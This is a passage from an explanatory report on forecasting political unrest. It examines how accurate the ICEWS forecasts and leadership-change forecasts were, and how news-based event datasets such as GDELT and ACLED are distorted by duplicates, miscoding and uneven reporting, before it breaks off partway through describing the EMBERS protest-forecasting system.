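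Other teams supplied agent-based models, in which a programmer creates a simulated population and gives each person or group rules for whom to support and when to protest. The programmer then runs the simulation many times and can treat the share of runs that end in rebellion as the probability of a rebellion. Such a model can represent a situation with no precedent in the data, but its forecasts are only as accurate as its rules.

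The system then averaged the models' forecasts, giving more weight to models that had predicted well. If three models estimate the risk at 10, 20 and 60 per cent and have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined forecast is 23 per cent.

### High scores and continuing wars

Sean O'Brien published the first results in 2010. According to Schneider and colleagues, the modellers used data from 1998 to 2004 to make eight quarterly forecasts for the following two years. Schrodt gives the ICEWS benchmarks for 2005 and 2006 as 80 per cent accuracy, 75 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall. A DARPA chart among Schrodt's slides shows that the team led by Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, exceeded the required scores for rebellion, insurgency, and ethnic or religious violence, which was enough to pass the first phase. The chart does not list domestic or international crises among the successes.

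A precision of 75 per cent is far higher than the 7 per cent that the Political Instability Task Force's model achieved when applied to every country. Most of the difference probably arises because the task force forecast onsets, while ICEWS scored incidence.

Using GDELT, a larger machine-coded collection of news events, Schrodt predicted the ICEWS rebellions of 2005 and 2006 with 91 per cent accuracy, 87 per cent precision and 67 per cent recall. These figures imply that about 21 in every 100 country-months had a rebellion. The model would correctly predict 14 of those 21, miss 7 and raise 2 false alarms.

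With a base rate that high, a forecast that each country will stay as it was last quarter is hard to beat. Suppose that in every quarter six of the 29 countries had a rebellion, and that over the two years two rebellions ended and two others began. This method would be wrong in only 4 of 232 cases. Its accuracy would be 98 per cent and its precision and recall 96 per cent, all well above the ICEWS benchmarks, even though it would have missed both new rebellions.

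O'Brien argued that models that rely on last period's outcome are unsuitable for forecasts meant to guide policy. It is reasonable to leave that outcome out of a model, since a commander learns little from a forecast that a war will continue. But the model still needs to be more accurate than a forecast that simply repeats last period's outcome.

Later tests by the Duke team help show how much of the success came from continuing conflicts. *Prediction versus Explanation?*, a post on the team's blog, Predictive Heuristics, reports results for a worldwide version of the model on new data. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the model caught 199 of 286 conflict cases and raised 33 false alarms, a precision of 86 per cent and a recall of 70 per cent. The post calls the 286 cases onsets, but only four civil wars began in the test period, and the model gave none of them an especially high probability.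 Nearly all of the 286 cases must therefore have belonged to conflicts already under way.

The team's first models for the Pacific region had AUCs between 0.92 and 0.98 on the test data. Ward and colleagues were wary of these scores because they had adjusted the models until they did well on that same test period, a risk they called "second-order over-fitting". They therefore checked the insurgency model on data from January to March 2011, which had not existed when they built it. The model's highest forecasts were for the Philippines and India, which both had long-running Maoist insurgencies. Nepal was a clear false alarm. The only miss was Cambodia, where the single recorded event may actually have been part of a border clash with Thailand. The model could clearly identify existing insurgencies, but no large new one began in those three months, so the check could not show whether it could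 predict one.

However, the team's models gave a very low probability to the ethnic violence in the Solomon Islands that lasted for five months of 2003, even though those months were in the data used to fit the models.

Lockheed Martin later advertised higher figures. Its *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)* lists the forecasts' accuracy as "more than 80 percent" in one place and "greater than 90%" in another, without describing a test for either. Neither figure would be impressive for a rare event. Schrodt's figures for ethnic and religious violence imply a base rate of about 5 per cent, so a forecaster who never predicted such violence would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

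### The dispute over the Arab uprisings

In 2011 the magazine *Wired* criticised ICEWS for missing the Arab uprisings. The system's builders replied on their blog that the project had covered only Asia at the time. They were right, as the list of 29 countries does not include Tunisia, Egypt, Libya, Syria or Yemen, so ICEWS made no forecasts for them.

The reply does not show that ICEWS would have done better with wider coverage, and the worldwide model suggests that it might not have. Four civil wars began in the worldwide model's test period. The model did best on Senegal, where it put the risk at about one in four in November 2011, the month before the war began. Predictive Heuristics describes the probabilities for Nigeria, Syria and Libya as low, with Syria's the highest at one in ten.

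One in ten is still far above the usual risk of a civil war in a given month, and an analyst might have taken it as a reason to look more closely at Syria. But by that standard, many other countries would deserve the same attention. In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) quantified this problem for an older, simpler model of civil war, applied to 2000–2009.

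| Threshold for a warning | Onsets caught, of 33 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 26 |
| 10% | 15 | 256 |
| 5% | 21 | 508 |

At a threshold of 10 per cent, about one warning in eighteen was right. The model used only country characteristics that change slowly, and the team expected event data to improve on it. Its results still show why a missed war can't be counted as a successful forecast just because the probability was "elevated", since most warnings at this threshold were false.

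### Did ICEWS foresee the fall of Paraguay's president?

Paraguay's parliament impeached and removed the president in June 2012. Three months earlier, analysts using ICEWS had forecast that a domestic political crisis might occur there, according to *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications. Mark Hoffman, a senior manager at Lockheed Martin, cited the case as an example of the "360-degree peripheral vision" the system was meant to provide.

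The claim is weaker than it sounds, because a domestic political crisis, as ICEWS defined it, could be a wave of strikes or a clash between two parties. Correctly forecasting one is not the same as forecasting whether or how the president will fall. It is also doubtful whether the removal counts as a coup, since the Duke team's list of irregular changes of leader covers all of 2012 and does not include Paraguay.

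AFCEA gives no probability for the forecast and no count of the other countries with a similar one. The count matters because Lockheed Martin lists coverage of five events in 167 countries, which makes 835 forecasts a month. If 5 per cent of them were false alarms, there would be about 40 each month, and a company could nearly always find a striking success among a few years' worth of forecasts. Goodman's *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter* also credits a different US-funded system with predicting the same impeachment.

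### Live forecasts of irregular leadership change

Ward and Andreas Beger, also at Duke, provided a much better test when they began publishing dated forecasts with probabilities. They worked for the Political Instability Task Force and used ICEWS event data. They forecast irregular leadership changes, in which a leader gains or loses power outside the country's laws and conventions.

*Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* counts 45 irregular leadership changes between March 2001 and March 2014. Military coups accounted for 35 per cent of them and mass protests for 38 per cent. Most of the rest were armed revolts or coups by people outside the military. The category includes both the overthrow of Muammar Gaddafi in Libya and the resignation of a Romanian prime minister after protests over austerity.

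The forecasts came from "split-population" models, which borrow from medical research on how long patients survive. An ordinary survival model assumes that every patient can die of the disease. Applied to governments, it would assume that Sweden is waiting for its next coup just as Mali is, only for longer. A split-population model instead estimates two things:

1. the probability that a country is at risk at all, mostly from slow-moving facts such as wealth
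2. the probability that an at-risk country will have an irregular change this month, given how long it has gone without one and what has been happening there, such as protests or quarrels within the government

The monthly forecast is the probability that a country belongs to the at-risk group multiplied by the monthly chance of a change in an at-risk country in its position. If these are 80 per cent and 1 per cent, the monthly forecast is 0.8 per cent, and the risk over six months adds up to 4.7 per cent. With the same 1 per cent monthly chance, a country that has a 2 per cent probability of being at risk gets a monthly forecast of 0.02 per cent.

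Nobody can observe whether a country is at risk, so the modellers labelled a period of stability "at risk" only if it ended in an irregular change of government. A government that was about to fall when the data ended would therefore have counted as safe.

The team built seven of these models on different themes, including protest, finance and unrest in neighbouring countries, and combined them in a weighted average. Nearly all the weight went to two models, the one on contagion from neighbours (68 per cent) and the one on internal conflict (29 per cent).

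The test data, from May 2012 to March 2014, contained eight changes in 3,772 country-months. On these data the combined model had an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 99.2 per cent, but a model that never predicted a change would have been 99.8 per cent accurate. The team also estimated precision by a looser standard, counting a warning as correct if a change occurred within six months of it. By that standard about half the warnings were correct, but the model caught only about a quarter of the changes.

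The table gives the countries with the highest probabilities in two rounds of live forecasts.

| Rank | April–September 2014 | January–June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ukraine, 28% | Burkina Faso, 5.8% |
| 2 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, 19% | Egypt, 5.5% |
| 3 | Yemen, 10% | Ukraine, 4.4% |
| 4 | Egypt, 7% | India, 3.8% |
| 5 | Thailand, 6% | Somalia, 3.8% |
| 6 | Guinea, 5% | Afghanistan, 3.5% |
| 7 | India, 4% | Nigeria, 3.0% |

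Thailand's army seized power on 22 May 2014. The team had delivered its forecasts two weeks earlier, using data up to March, so Thailand's fifth place was a real success for the ranking. It was not much of a surprise by then, since a court had removed the prime minister the day before delivery. Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) found it "mildly reassuring" that such forecasts seemed to be improving. A reader asked whether the forecast had therefore put the chance of no irregular change at 91 per cent, and Beger confirmed that it had. (The figure in the table would make it 94 per cent.)

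Beger's defence, that the events are very rare, is fair. The 20 highest probabilities for that period add up to about 1.2, so one change among those countries is roughly what the model implied. Ukraine, ranked first at 28 per cent, chose its next president in an election, but a probability that low doesn't make this an error. It would take many more rounds of forecasts to find out whether the probabilities were right.

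### How the 2015 forecasts missed Yemen

The second round went worse. Yemen's president resigned in January 2015 and fled to Saudi Arabia in March, after the Houthi rebel movement had taken the capital. The team had published a main list of seven countries, which it expected to include half of all changes of government, and a longer list of 32, which it expected to include three-quarters. Yemen ranked 33rd, one place too low for the longer list.

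This puzzled the team because Yemen had ranked third the year before. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) traces the fall to three changes in the data and models:

- The team had added data from the 1990s, when the archive held far fewer news stories, and had to correct for the difference in volume.
- It had dropped some variables from its models because they were not available for the 1990s.
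- It had replaced suspicious figures for the share of Yemen's population excluded from power.

The last change concerned the variable for excluded population, whose source ended in 2010. An imputation program had filled in the later years, and it put Yemen's excluded population at about 20 per cent from 2011, although the last real value was zero. The imputed figures also varied from month to month, which is impossible in a yearly dataset. When the team carried the last real value forward instead, Yemen's rank dropped. Undoing any one of the three changes did not restore it.

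Yemen's third place in 2014 therefore depended partly on a figure that was probably wrong. If the president had lost power that summer, the forecast would have looked like a success, and nobody would have had a reason to check the data.

The models partly tracked events in Yemen. Protests and fighting in August 2014 moved the country up to ninth place in September, the month the Houthis took the capital. Yemen then fell in the ranking as the number of recorded events dropped, even though the government's position was getting worse. The forecasts for 2015 used data up to December, so they could not include the trouble in January. The team concluded that Yemen gave it little reason to change its methods. It also conceded that its AUCs were in the high 0.8s and that it was "just starting to scratch the surface" on precision.

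The team got faster at issuing forecasts. Ward and Beger (2017) report in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* that during 2015 they issued forecasts every month, between five days and two weeks into each six-month window. They also recommend building a forecast from separate thematic models, because forecasters can then replace a weak part without rebuilding the whole.

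### Forecasting coups alone

Forecasting only coups makes the events less varied, but the probabilities stay low. In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) ranked 161 countries and put Burundi first, with a 12 per cent chance of a coup attempt that year. Turkey had a 10 per cent chance, split into 4 per cent for a successful coup and 6 per cent for a failed one. The United States came 103rd with 2 per cent. Ward and Beger attribute this to its high infant mortality for a rich country, but infant mortality seems unlikely to have much to do with the chance of a coup there.

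The forecasts added up to about five attempts worldwide, and Ward and Beger thought this was probably too many. They had trained their models mostly on data from decades with five to ten attempts a year, but there had been only two to four a year since 2001, which is another case of drift.

Ward and Beger also checked whether the models would have predicted the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016. Using only earlier data, the models ranked Turkey 11th for a failed coup and 26th for any coup attempt, up sharply from the year before. Ward and Beger count this as a success, but it is a modest one, because 25 countries ranked higher for any attempt and they ran the test after they knew the outcome.

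### Why these events are so hard to forecast

Forty-five changes of government in thirteen years would be a small sample to learn from even if they all had the same causes, but military coup plots and mass protests have little in common. The test period contained only eight changes, which also limits how well the forecasts can be tested.

Coup plotters also try to keep their plans out of the news. Event data may include a public quarrel between a president and the army, but they can't include a plot that leaves no public trace before the coup begins. Ward and Beger acknowledge that they have no measure of what happens inside the Kremlin or the White House.

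Even someone who knew about the plot might not be able to tell whether it would succeed, because each participant's choice depends on what the others do. Suppose that ten officers in one country are willing to join a coup. The first will act alone, the second will join if one other has, the third if two others have, and so on, so all ten end up joining. Another country is identical except that the second officer wants to see two others move first. There, the first officer acts, nobody follows, and the coup collapses, even though the two countries would look the same in any dataset.

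Ward and Beger write that staging a coup is partly a matter of making it look as if it has already succeeded, which is why plotters used to seize the radio station. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the president reversed that impression by urging citizens to resist in a video call to a television channel. A forecast made a month earlier could hardly have accounted for that call.

A government may collapse faster than a monthly system can update. The Taliban captured their first provincial capital of the 2021 offensive on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August. In Syria, rebels began their final offensive on 27 November 2024, and Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December. A model with data up to the end of the month before each government fell would have had no record of the first provincial capital's capture in Afghanistan, and only four days of the offensive in Syria. In Niger, the president's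 own guards detained him on 26 July 2023 without any preceding offensive.

Any sensible list of high-risk countries would have included Afghanistan and Syria, which had been at war for years, and Niger, which had had a coup in 2010. A high place in a risk ranking would therefore not amount to a prediction of any of these events. Showing that a system predicted one of them would require a dated probability for the right period, preferably one that had risen well above the country's usual level.

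Gleditsch (2017), in *Ornithology and varieties of conflict*, objects to this kind of examination. He argues that an excessive focus on "black swans", or surprises that are hard to forecast, draws attention away from the regularities that models can find in more common events. This is a good defence of the research, but a weaker one of ICEWS, whose maker used the surprise in Paraguay to advertise it.

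### What became of ICEWS

US commands in the Pacific and Latin America tested ICEWS in 2010 and 2011. By 2015, according to AFCEA, it had moved from research to a programme of record, which has a regular place in the defence budget. US Strategic Command's planning network included a classified version.

In March 2015 the event data appeared on Harvard's public archive, where academics could use them for the first time. Lustick, O'Brien and colleagues also released the *ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set*, a monthly record of whether each event of interest had occurred in each country, which is needed to score the forecasts. The archive now marks that record as no longer supported. A newer machine-coded dataset, POLECAT, has replaced the ICEWS event data.

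## GDELT: how news coverage distorts the event record

The Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT) is the largest archive of event data compiled by software from news reports. UCLA (2013) reports that its first release, in April 2013, held more than 200 million records from 1979 to mid-2012. The political scientist Jay Ulfelder expected GDELT to launch "a thousand dissertations", and by August a protest map based on its data had drawn 150,000 views.

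GDELT is meant to be a complete catalogue of what the media reported, while ICEWS is meant to be a chronology of what happened, according to Predictive Heuristics' *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison* (2013). As the volume of news grew, the number of GDELT events therefore rose exponentially, while the number of ICEWS events stayed fairly stable. Many users treated both datasets as records of what happened.

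### How software codes a sentence

Both projects use Conflict and Mediation Event Observations (CAMEO), a scheme that sorts political actions into 20 main categories, from public statements to mass violence, and some 300 finer types. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016), in *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events*, illustrate it with the sentence "Secretary of State John Kerry complained about Russia's support of Syria's Bashar al-Assad". A dictionary-based program handles it roughly like this:

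1. It splits the sentence into subject, verb and object.
2. It looks up the names in a dictionary of actors, which lists Kerry under the US government and Russia under the Russian government.
3. It looks up "complained about" in a dictionary of verb phrases, which assigns the phrase to the category "disapprove".
4. It writes the record: US government, disapprove, Russian government.

A separate table, the Goldstein scale, can then convert the action into a number from −10 for the most hostile acts to +10 for the most cooperative. The record leaves out Syria, the subject of the complaint.

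Schrodt compares matching a phrase to fitting a key in a lock. An early program had about a thousand political actors in its dictionary, and the one for ICEWS has more than 100,000. A larger dictionary lets the program recognise more sentences, but the program still can't determine what a sentence is about. In June 2019, when the United States and Iran were in a war of words, ICEWS wrongly recorded 25 events in which they fought with artillery and tanks in Washington, DC. That same year, GDELT coded an article about protecting cows in India as the use of conventional military force.

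Wang and colleagues point out that reading one sentence at a time also makes it hard to tell old events from new ones. An article on the tenth anniversary of a massacre may contain a sentence that could have been written on the day it happened, and the program may record a second massacre, dated ten years after the first.

Automated systems can also misidentify locations. ICEWS once recorded an abduction in Chikore, Zimbabwe, but no abduction had occurred and no such place exists. Chikore was the surname of an airline executive in the news.

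### One incident, many records

A human coder who finds thirty articles about a car bombing reads them together and writes one record, but a program codes each article separately. News agencies update their stories as the death toll rises, newspapers reprint them with small changes, and each version can produce its own record.

The usual remedy for duplicate records is a "One-A-Day" filter, which keeps only one record for each combination of actors, type of action and day. Schrodt, who helped develop the filter, explains that it works badly when there are many sources. Correct records of the same event are identical, so the filter merges them into one, but incorrect records differ from each other, so more of them survive.

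Suppose a program puts 80 per cent of articles in the right category, about the precision Schrodt gives for the newer ICEWS coder, and spreads its errors evenly over the other 19 main categories.

| Articles about one incident | Chance of at least one correct record | Average number of wrong records after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.6 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 1.9 |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 7.8 |

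With fifty articles, the filter leaves one correct record and about eight wrong ones, even though the program was right four times out of five. Real errors cluster in similar categories, so the filter would probably remove more of them, but mistakes about the actors would add other wrong records. After the first few articles, additional ones add almost nothing but errors.

Schrodt suggests grouping the articles about an incident before coding them, as Google News does, but in 2015 he knew of no event dataset that did this. Another approach is to treat repetition as useful information. The GDELT Project's *Data Format Codebook V 1.03* (2013) lists measures of an event's "importance" based on media attention. Schrodt expects these to add a lot of noise and to favour places that already get heavy coverage. The attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris in January 2015 produced far more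 stories than attacks in Nigeria, Iraq and Syria at about the same time that killed many more people.

### The Nigerian kidnappings

On 14 April 2014, the armed group Boko Haram abducted 276 schoolgirls from Chibok, a town in north-eastern Nigeria. The data journalism site FiveThirtyEight then used GDELT to examine whether kidnapping in the country was getting worse. The site reported 2,285 kidnappings in the first four months of the year, 151 of them on the day of the Chibok abduction.

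OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data* explains that the 151 "kidnappings" were reports of a single abduction. The long-term trend was also implausible, since FiveThirtyEight's chart showed far fewer kidnappings per day in the 2000s, when insurgents in the Niger Delta used kidnapping much more than Boko Haram later did. The apparent rise came from growth in the amount of news that GDELT collected.

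FiveThirtyEight tried to fix the chart by dividing the number of kidnapping records by the number of all GDELT records worldwide for the same day. This corrects for growth in the archive as a whole, but not for a sudden rise in the world's interest in Nigeria, which was the main problem in April 2014.

A second article, on 13 May, mapped the kidnappings and showed them concentrated in the middle of the country. GDELT had assigned reports that named no place more specific than Nigeria to a default point near the centre. OpenNews locates this point in Kaduna state, which had violence, but rarely on the scale of Borno state, where Chibok lies.

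FiveThirtyEight soon conceded in an editor's note that GDELT is a collection of media reports and that the site should not have published the map at all. It also admitted that GDELT often fails to remove duplicates when reports conflict, as they did about Chibok, where the reported number of missing girls changed repeatedly. Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014) reproduces the note.

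This was an easy mistake to make. The GDELT Project's blog post *FiveThirtyEight Explores Nigerian Kidnapping Trends Using GDELT* (2014) called the first article "great" six days before the second was published.

### How many protest records describe a protest?

In 2013 Ward, Beger and four colleagues compared how GDELT and ICEWS recorded protests in Egypt and Turkey and fighting in Syria during 2011 and 2012. They concluded that GDELT overstated the number of events "by a substantial margin", while ICEWS missed some. The team was not neutral, since it had built forecasting models for ICEWS, and it acknowledged that nobody had a reliable list of real events to check either dataset against.

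Wang and colleagues also added two datasets that relied on people. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation had compiled the Gold Standard Report by hand from Latin American and international news. The University of Illinois had built SPEED, the Social, Political, and Economic Event Database, using both software and human coding. If all four datasets recorded protests well, their counts should rise and fall together.

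| Datasets compared | Agreement on protests |
|---|---|
| GDELT and the Gold Standard Report | Correlation of 0.22 |
| ICEWS and the Gold Standard Report | Correlation of 0.23 |
| GDELT and ICEWS | Correlation of 0.32 |
| GDELT and SPEED | Same-day match for 17% of records |
| ICEWS and SPEED | Same-day match for 10% of records |

Even at the strongest of these correlations, one dataset accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. Some of the disagreement reflects different focuses rather than errors, since the Gold Standard Report concentrates on local issues and ICEWS began with relations between states. Agreement was better for weekly and monthly counts, for countries that the Western press covers often, such as Brazil, and for very large surges. Both automated systems clearly picked up Venezuela's wave of protests in early 2014.

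Wang and colleagues then checked whether GDELT's protest records described protests. Of the 431,549 records up to 2 July 2014, 344,481 had a working link to the article. Removing duplicates, old events and articles without suitable keywords left 113,932. A classifier identified only 49.5 per cent of these as referring to actual protests, and human coders who checked 1,000 records got a similar result. Overall, the researchers conclude that 21 per cent of the working links led to a true protest, though the counts they print imply about 16 per cent. ICEWS did much better. About 80 per cent of its keyword-filtered records described protests, and fewer than 20 per cent of its records were duplicates.

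GDELT also records locations less accurately the further an event is from a major city, as Hammond and Weidmann (2014) found by comparing it with human-coded data. Better software can reduce this problem when the article names the right place. *Geolocating Political Events in Text* (2019) describes a neural network, trained on 8,000 labelled sentences, that linked events to their locations as well as human annotators did.

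### Incidents that reporters miss

GDELT's software codes events from news articles, so it misses events that nobody reported. To measure this reporting bias, researchers need a record of violence that does not depend on journalists, and such records are rare. One became available when WikiLeaks published the US military's internal log of the war in Afghanistan.

An early comparison found that ACLED and the military log identified the same violent provinces and the same months of escalation. *The higher the better?* (Weidmann 2013) tested whether they also agreed on place and time together. It compared records of deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition forces in 2008 and 2009. ACLED had 2,568 of these clashes and the military log had 3,559.

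| Unit | Units with violence in the military log | Correlation between the two records |
|---|---|---|
| Province and month | 62% | 0.68 |
| District and week | 5.9% | 0.29 |
| 20-kilometre cell and three days | 0.6% | 0.15 |

ACLED captured 85 per cent of the cases in which the military recorded deadly violence when the data were grouped by province and month, but less than half when the data were grouped by district and week. People coded both records, so software errors did not cause the discrepancies. Both the news coverage and the military log had gaps, as the log lacked most of the district-weeks that ACLED marked as violent.

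Weidmann later compared incidents recorded in both a news-based dataset and the military's, and summarised the results for the political science site Good Authority. In only about half of the 1,077 matched pairs was the news-based location within 15 kilometres of the military's GPS position. Errors were larger in thinly populated areas, where there were fewer witnesses. Casualty figures agreed in about half the cases, and the media showed no general tendency to exaggerate or understate them.

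A location error of 15 kilometres hardly matters when counting events by province, but in a grid of 55-kilometre cells, an error of that size in a random direction puts an event in the wrong cell about one time in three.

Missing incidents do more harm when the gaps follow a pattern. Mobile phones, for example, help witnesses reach reporters. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2016) checked which insurgent attacks on the military's list for Afghanistan had appeared in the international news, and found that attacks in areas with mobile coverage were more likely to have been reported. Studies based on news data had suggested that phones encourage insurgent violence, perhaps by helping fighters coordinate. Mobile coverage seemed to go with more violence when only the reported attacks were counted, but Weidmann (2015) found no effect in the full military list.

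Weidmann also proposed a test for places without military records. An attack that kills twenty people will make the news with or without phones, so if phones appear to increase violence only because they increase reporting, the effect should shrink as attacks get deadlier. It did shrink in the data behind a well-known study of phones and violence in Africa. *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017) responded with further sensitivity tests, some of which showed no sign of reporting bias. In *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence* (2017), Croicu and Kreutz found that access to communication technology improved reports of violence in Africa only very slightly. But they measured how precisely reports dated events, so their results don't cover events that never reached the news.

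The African evidence is therefore disputed, but the Afghan comparison is direct. It means a forecaster could mistake increased reporting after a district gets its first mobile mast for the arrival of an insurgency.

Other gaps result from editors' choices. For *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets* (2023), Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues interviewed journalists who had covered conflicts around the world. One said that attacks on the security forces in Burkina Faso had become so regular that they no longer made international headlines. A model that relied on those headlines could show a lull while the war was getting worse. The researchers also followed the Associated Press's coverage plans for a month in 2023 and found 65 relevant events, mostly protests. The agency planned only photographs or video for 25 of them, so those events would have produced no article for a text-based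 program to code.

Elections are a particular concern for early warning. *Systematic Measurement Error in Election Violence Data* (von Borzyskowski and Wahman, 2019) compared event data with surveys of election monitors and found that the data under-reported violence throughout the election cycle, especially in sparsely populated areas. Event data also tend to miss non-lethal events. Croicu and Eck compared troop movements that peacekeepers recorded in Darfur with those in ACLED and found no overlap. This gap matters for forecasting because troops often move before they fight.

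Adding news sources may not help much if they all watch the same places. Kwak and An, in *Two Tales of the World*, compared GDELT with Event Registry, another global news archive. The two differed greatly in size and sources, yet were very similar in which countries they covered. Individual outlets vary far more. The GDELT Project's *How Is Television News Covering Nigerian Kidnappings?* counted 9,379 mentions of Nigeria on Al Jazeera in a little over a year, and 308 on CNN. (Between conflicts, the gap in English-language coverage per event can be as large as 224-fold.)

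### When only the reporting changes

Suppose armed groups carry out 20 attacks a month in a province. Reporters cover five of them, and each attack covered results in four articles, so an archive that fails to remove duplicates gains 20 records. The next month there are another 20 attacks, but more reporters have arrived and they cover ten. The archive gains 40 records, and a model that has learned to associate a doubling with escalation raises an alarm.

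Removing duplicates reduces 20 records to 5 and 40 to 10, so the count still doubles. The other common fix is to divide the number of articles about violence by the total number of articles about the province. Whether this works depends on why coverage grew.

| | Attacks | Attacks reported | Articles about attacks | All articles | Share about attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 20 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
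| Second month: all coverage doubles | 20 | 10 | 40 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| Second month: only coverage of attacks doubles | 20 | 10 | 40 | 1,020 | 3.9% |
| Second month: attacks double, and so does all coverage | 40 | 10 | 40 | 2,000 | 2.0% |

The adjustment removes the false alarm if a new bureau covers all kinds of news, but fails if reporters come only for the violence, as many did after Chibok. In the last row, actual attacks have doubled and reporters still reach only a quarter of them, but their stories on other subjects keep the adjusted figure from showing the escalation. All three versions of the second month have ten reported attacks, so a forecaster cannot tell from the event record which one is true.

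Testing against the same record would not reveal the mistake either, because the record would also show ten attacks in the third month if the reporters stayed.

### What aggregation can repair

Schrodt defends noisy event data by arguing that a statistical model does not need every record to be right, and that Somalia and Switzerland will look different even in bad data. In tests by a project that Schrodt does not name, models that used only event data usually performed about as well as models that used only slow-moving country statistics. Schrodt also compared ICEWS, which draws on about 200 sources, with data from a single BBC monitoring service. Their weekly counts had a typical correlation of about 0.45, which Schrodt thought surprisingly high for such different collections.

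This defence is sound for random errors, which partly cancel out when records are added up over a large area and a long period. That helps explain how Schrodt could use GDELT to predict the rebellions that ICEWS tracked, most of which were probably already under way. Adding up records does not cancel errors that all lean in the same direction, such as the neglect of remote districts. It also loses the detail that an aid agency needs, and it works least well for the first few incidents of a new conflict, when there are few records to add up.

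### Disagreements between human-coded datasets

Human coding removes most of the absurd records, but careful projects can still differ widely on the same country. In 2023 Clionadh Raleigh, Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke compared four datasets, including their own, ACLED. They opened with Mexico in 2021, where they said ACLED had recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and UCDP 28.

UCDP's director, Öberg (2025), disputes this comparison in *Measurement Sophistry*, explaining that the 28 deaths belong to just one of UCDP's three categories, deliberate attacks on civilians, and that the other two also include civilian deaths.

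| Mexico, 2021 | ACLED | UCDP |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | About 8,300 | Almost 19,000 |
| Deaths identified as civilian | 6,739 | 110 |

UCDP classified more than 18,000 of the dead as "unknown" because its sources seldom show whether a victim belonged to a gang. Mexico's violence looks deadlier overall in UCDP's data but more dangerous to civilians in ACLED's. A model trained on one dataset could fail badly when tested on the other.

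Öberg also rejects the claim that UCDP had no record of violence by Pokot militias in Kenya. UCDP recorded nine conflicts involving the Pokot, with more than twice as many deaths as ACLED recorded. The two sides largely agree about the facts in the Philippines. ACLED counted about 1,500 deaths there in 2020 and UCDP counted 374, mainly because ACLED includes killings in the government's drug war, which fall outside UCDP's definitions.

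Both sides were defending their own data. Öberg's corrections on Mexico and the Pokot are more persuasive than the original comparison because they are specific and easy to check against UCDP's public records. Öberg and Yilmaz (2025), in *Measurement issues in conflict event data*, went through the same cases and attributed most of the differences to detailed coding rules, standards for judging sources and misrepresentations of UCDP's data, and less to the choice of sources and the minimum number of deaths. A user therefore can't predict from their headline definitions alone how two datasets will differ.

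### GDELT and ACLED after the criticism

GDELT's second version has one table with a row for each event and another with a row for each article that mentions it, according to Devec's wiki page *Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone*. This makes it easier to avoid confusing the two, as FiveThirtyEight did. Duplicates remain because GDELT, which updates every 15 minutes, looks for repeated reports of an event only within the first 15 minutes. A story published that evening with a revised death toll can still become a new event. The GDELT Project lets users search the entire archive through Google's BigQuery service and get results almost at once, so making a chart of kidnappings takes far less effort than checking what the records contain.

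ACLED has kept human coders and looked for sources closer to the violence. By 2023, a network of local sources supplied 69 per cent of its events in Somalia, and more than half of its single-source events worldwide came from reports in languages other than English. Its coverage is probably much better now than in the Afghan data that Weidmann examined. But a new local partner can suddenly raise the number of recorded attacks in a district, just as the extra reporters did in the example above. Forecasters who use ACLED therefore need to know when its sources changed.

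## EMBERS: daily forecasts of protest scored by outsiders

Some news reports announce a strike or march before it happens. Starting in November 2012, EMBERS (Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates) used such announcements directly to forecast protests in ten Latin American countries. A team led by Virginia Tech built it for Open Source Indicators, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. "Open source" here means publicly available data.

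According to Reed's *Open Source Indicators Project*, IARPA chose the MITRE Corporation as the programme's outside evaluator in November 2011, then selected three competing research teams, from Virginia Tech, HRL Laboratories and BBN. Work began in April 2012 and formal scoring ended in March 2015. EMBERS emailed each warning to IARPA and MITRE as soon as it produced it, and the email's date counted as the forecast date. This was a true-future test because MITRE received the forecasts before it knew the outcomes. According to a project flyer, the contract was worth over $15 million and EMBERS was named the programme's winner in March 2014.

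### Five models and one stream of warnings

Each warning gave the date and city of a protest, the group that would take part, their reason, whether it would be violent, and a probability. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes five models that ran in parallel.

| Model | Data | Basis for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Planned protest | News, blogs, tweets, Facebook event pages | A call to protest that gives a future date |
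| Volume | Tweets, news, blogs, exchange rates, use of the anonymity network Tor, ICEWS and GDELT events | Daily levels that have tended to precede protests |
| Dynamic query expansion | Tweets | Clusters of tweets about a new grievance |
| Cascades | Tweets | Messages on a topic spreading from user to user |
| Baseline | MITRE's list of past protests | A kind of protest that occurred at least twice in the last three months |

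The planned-protest model did much of the work. Muthiah, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators*, explain its steps:

1. It searches for phrases that suggest organisation, such as "plan" close to "protest". The team compiled 112 phrases for news and blogs and 156 for tweets.
2. It looks for a future date in the same sentence and works out which day is meant. "Friday" in a tweet of 10 June 2014 becomes 13 June. This step was right just over 80 per cent of the time.
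3. It infers the location. One Venezuelan article about a student march named several districts and quoted a suburban mayor, and the model settled on Caracas with a confidence of 0.42, against 0.26 for the next candidates.

To avoid false alarms, the model ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets.

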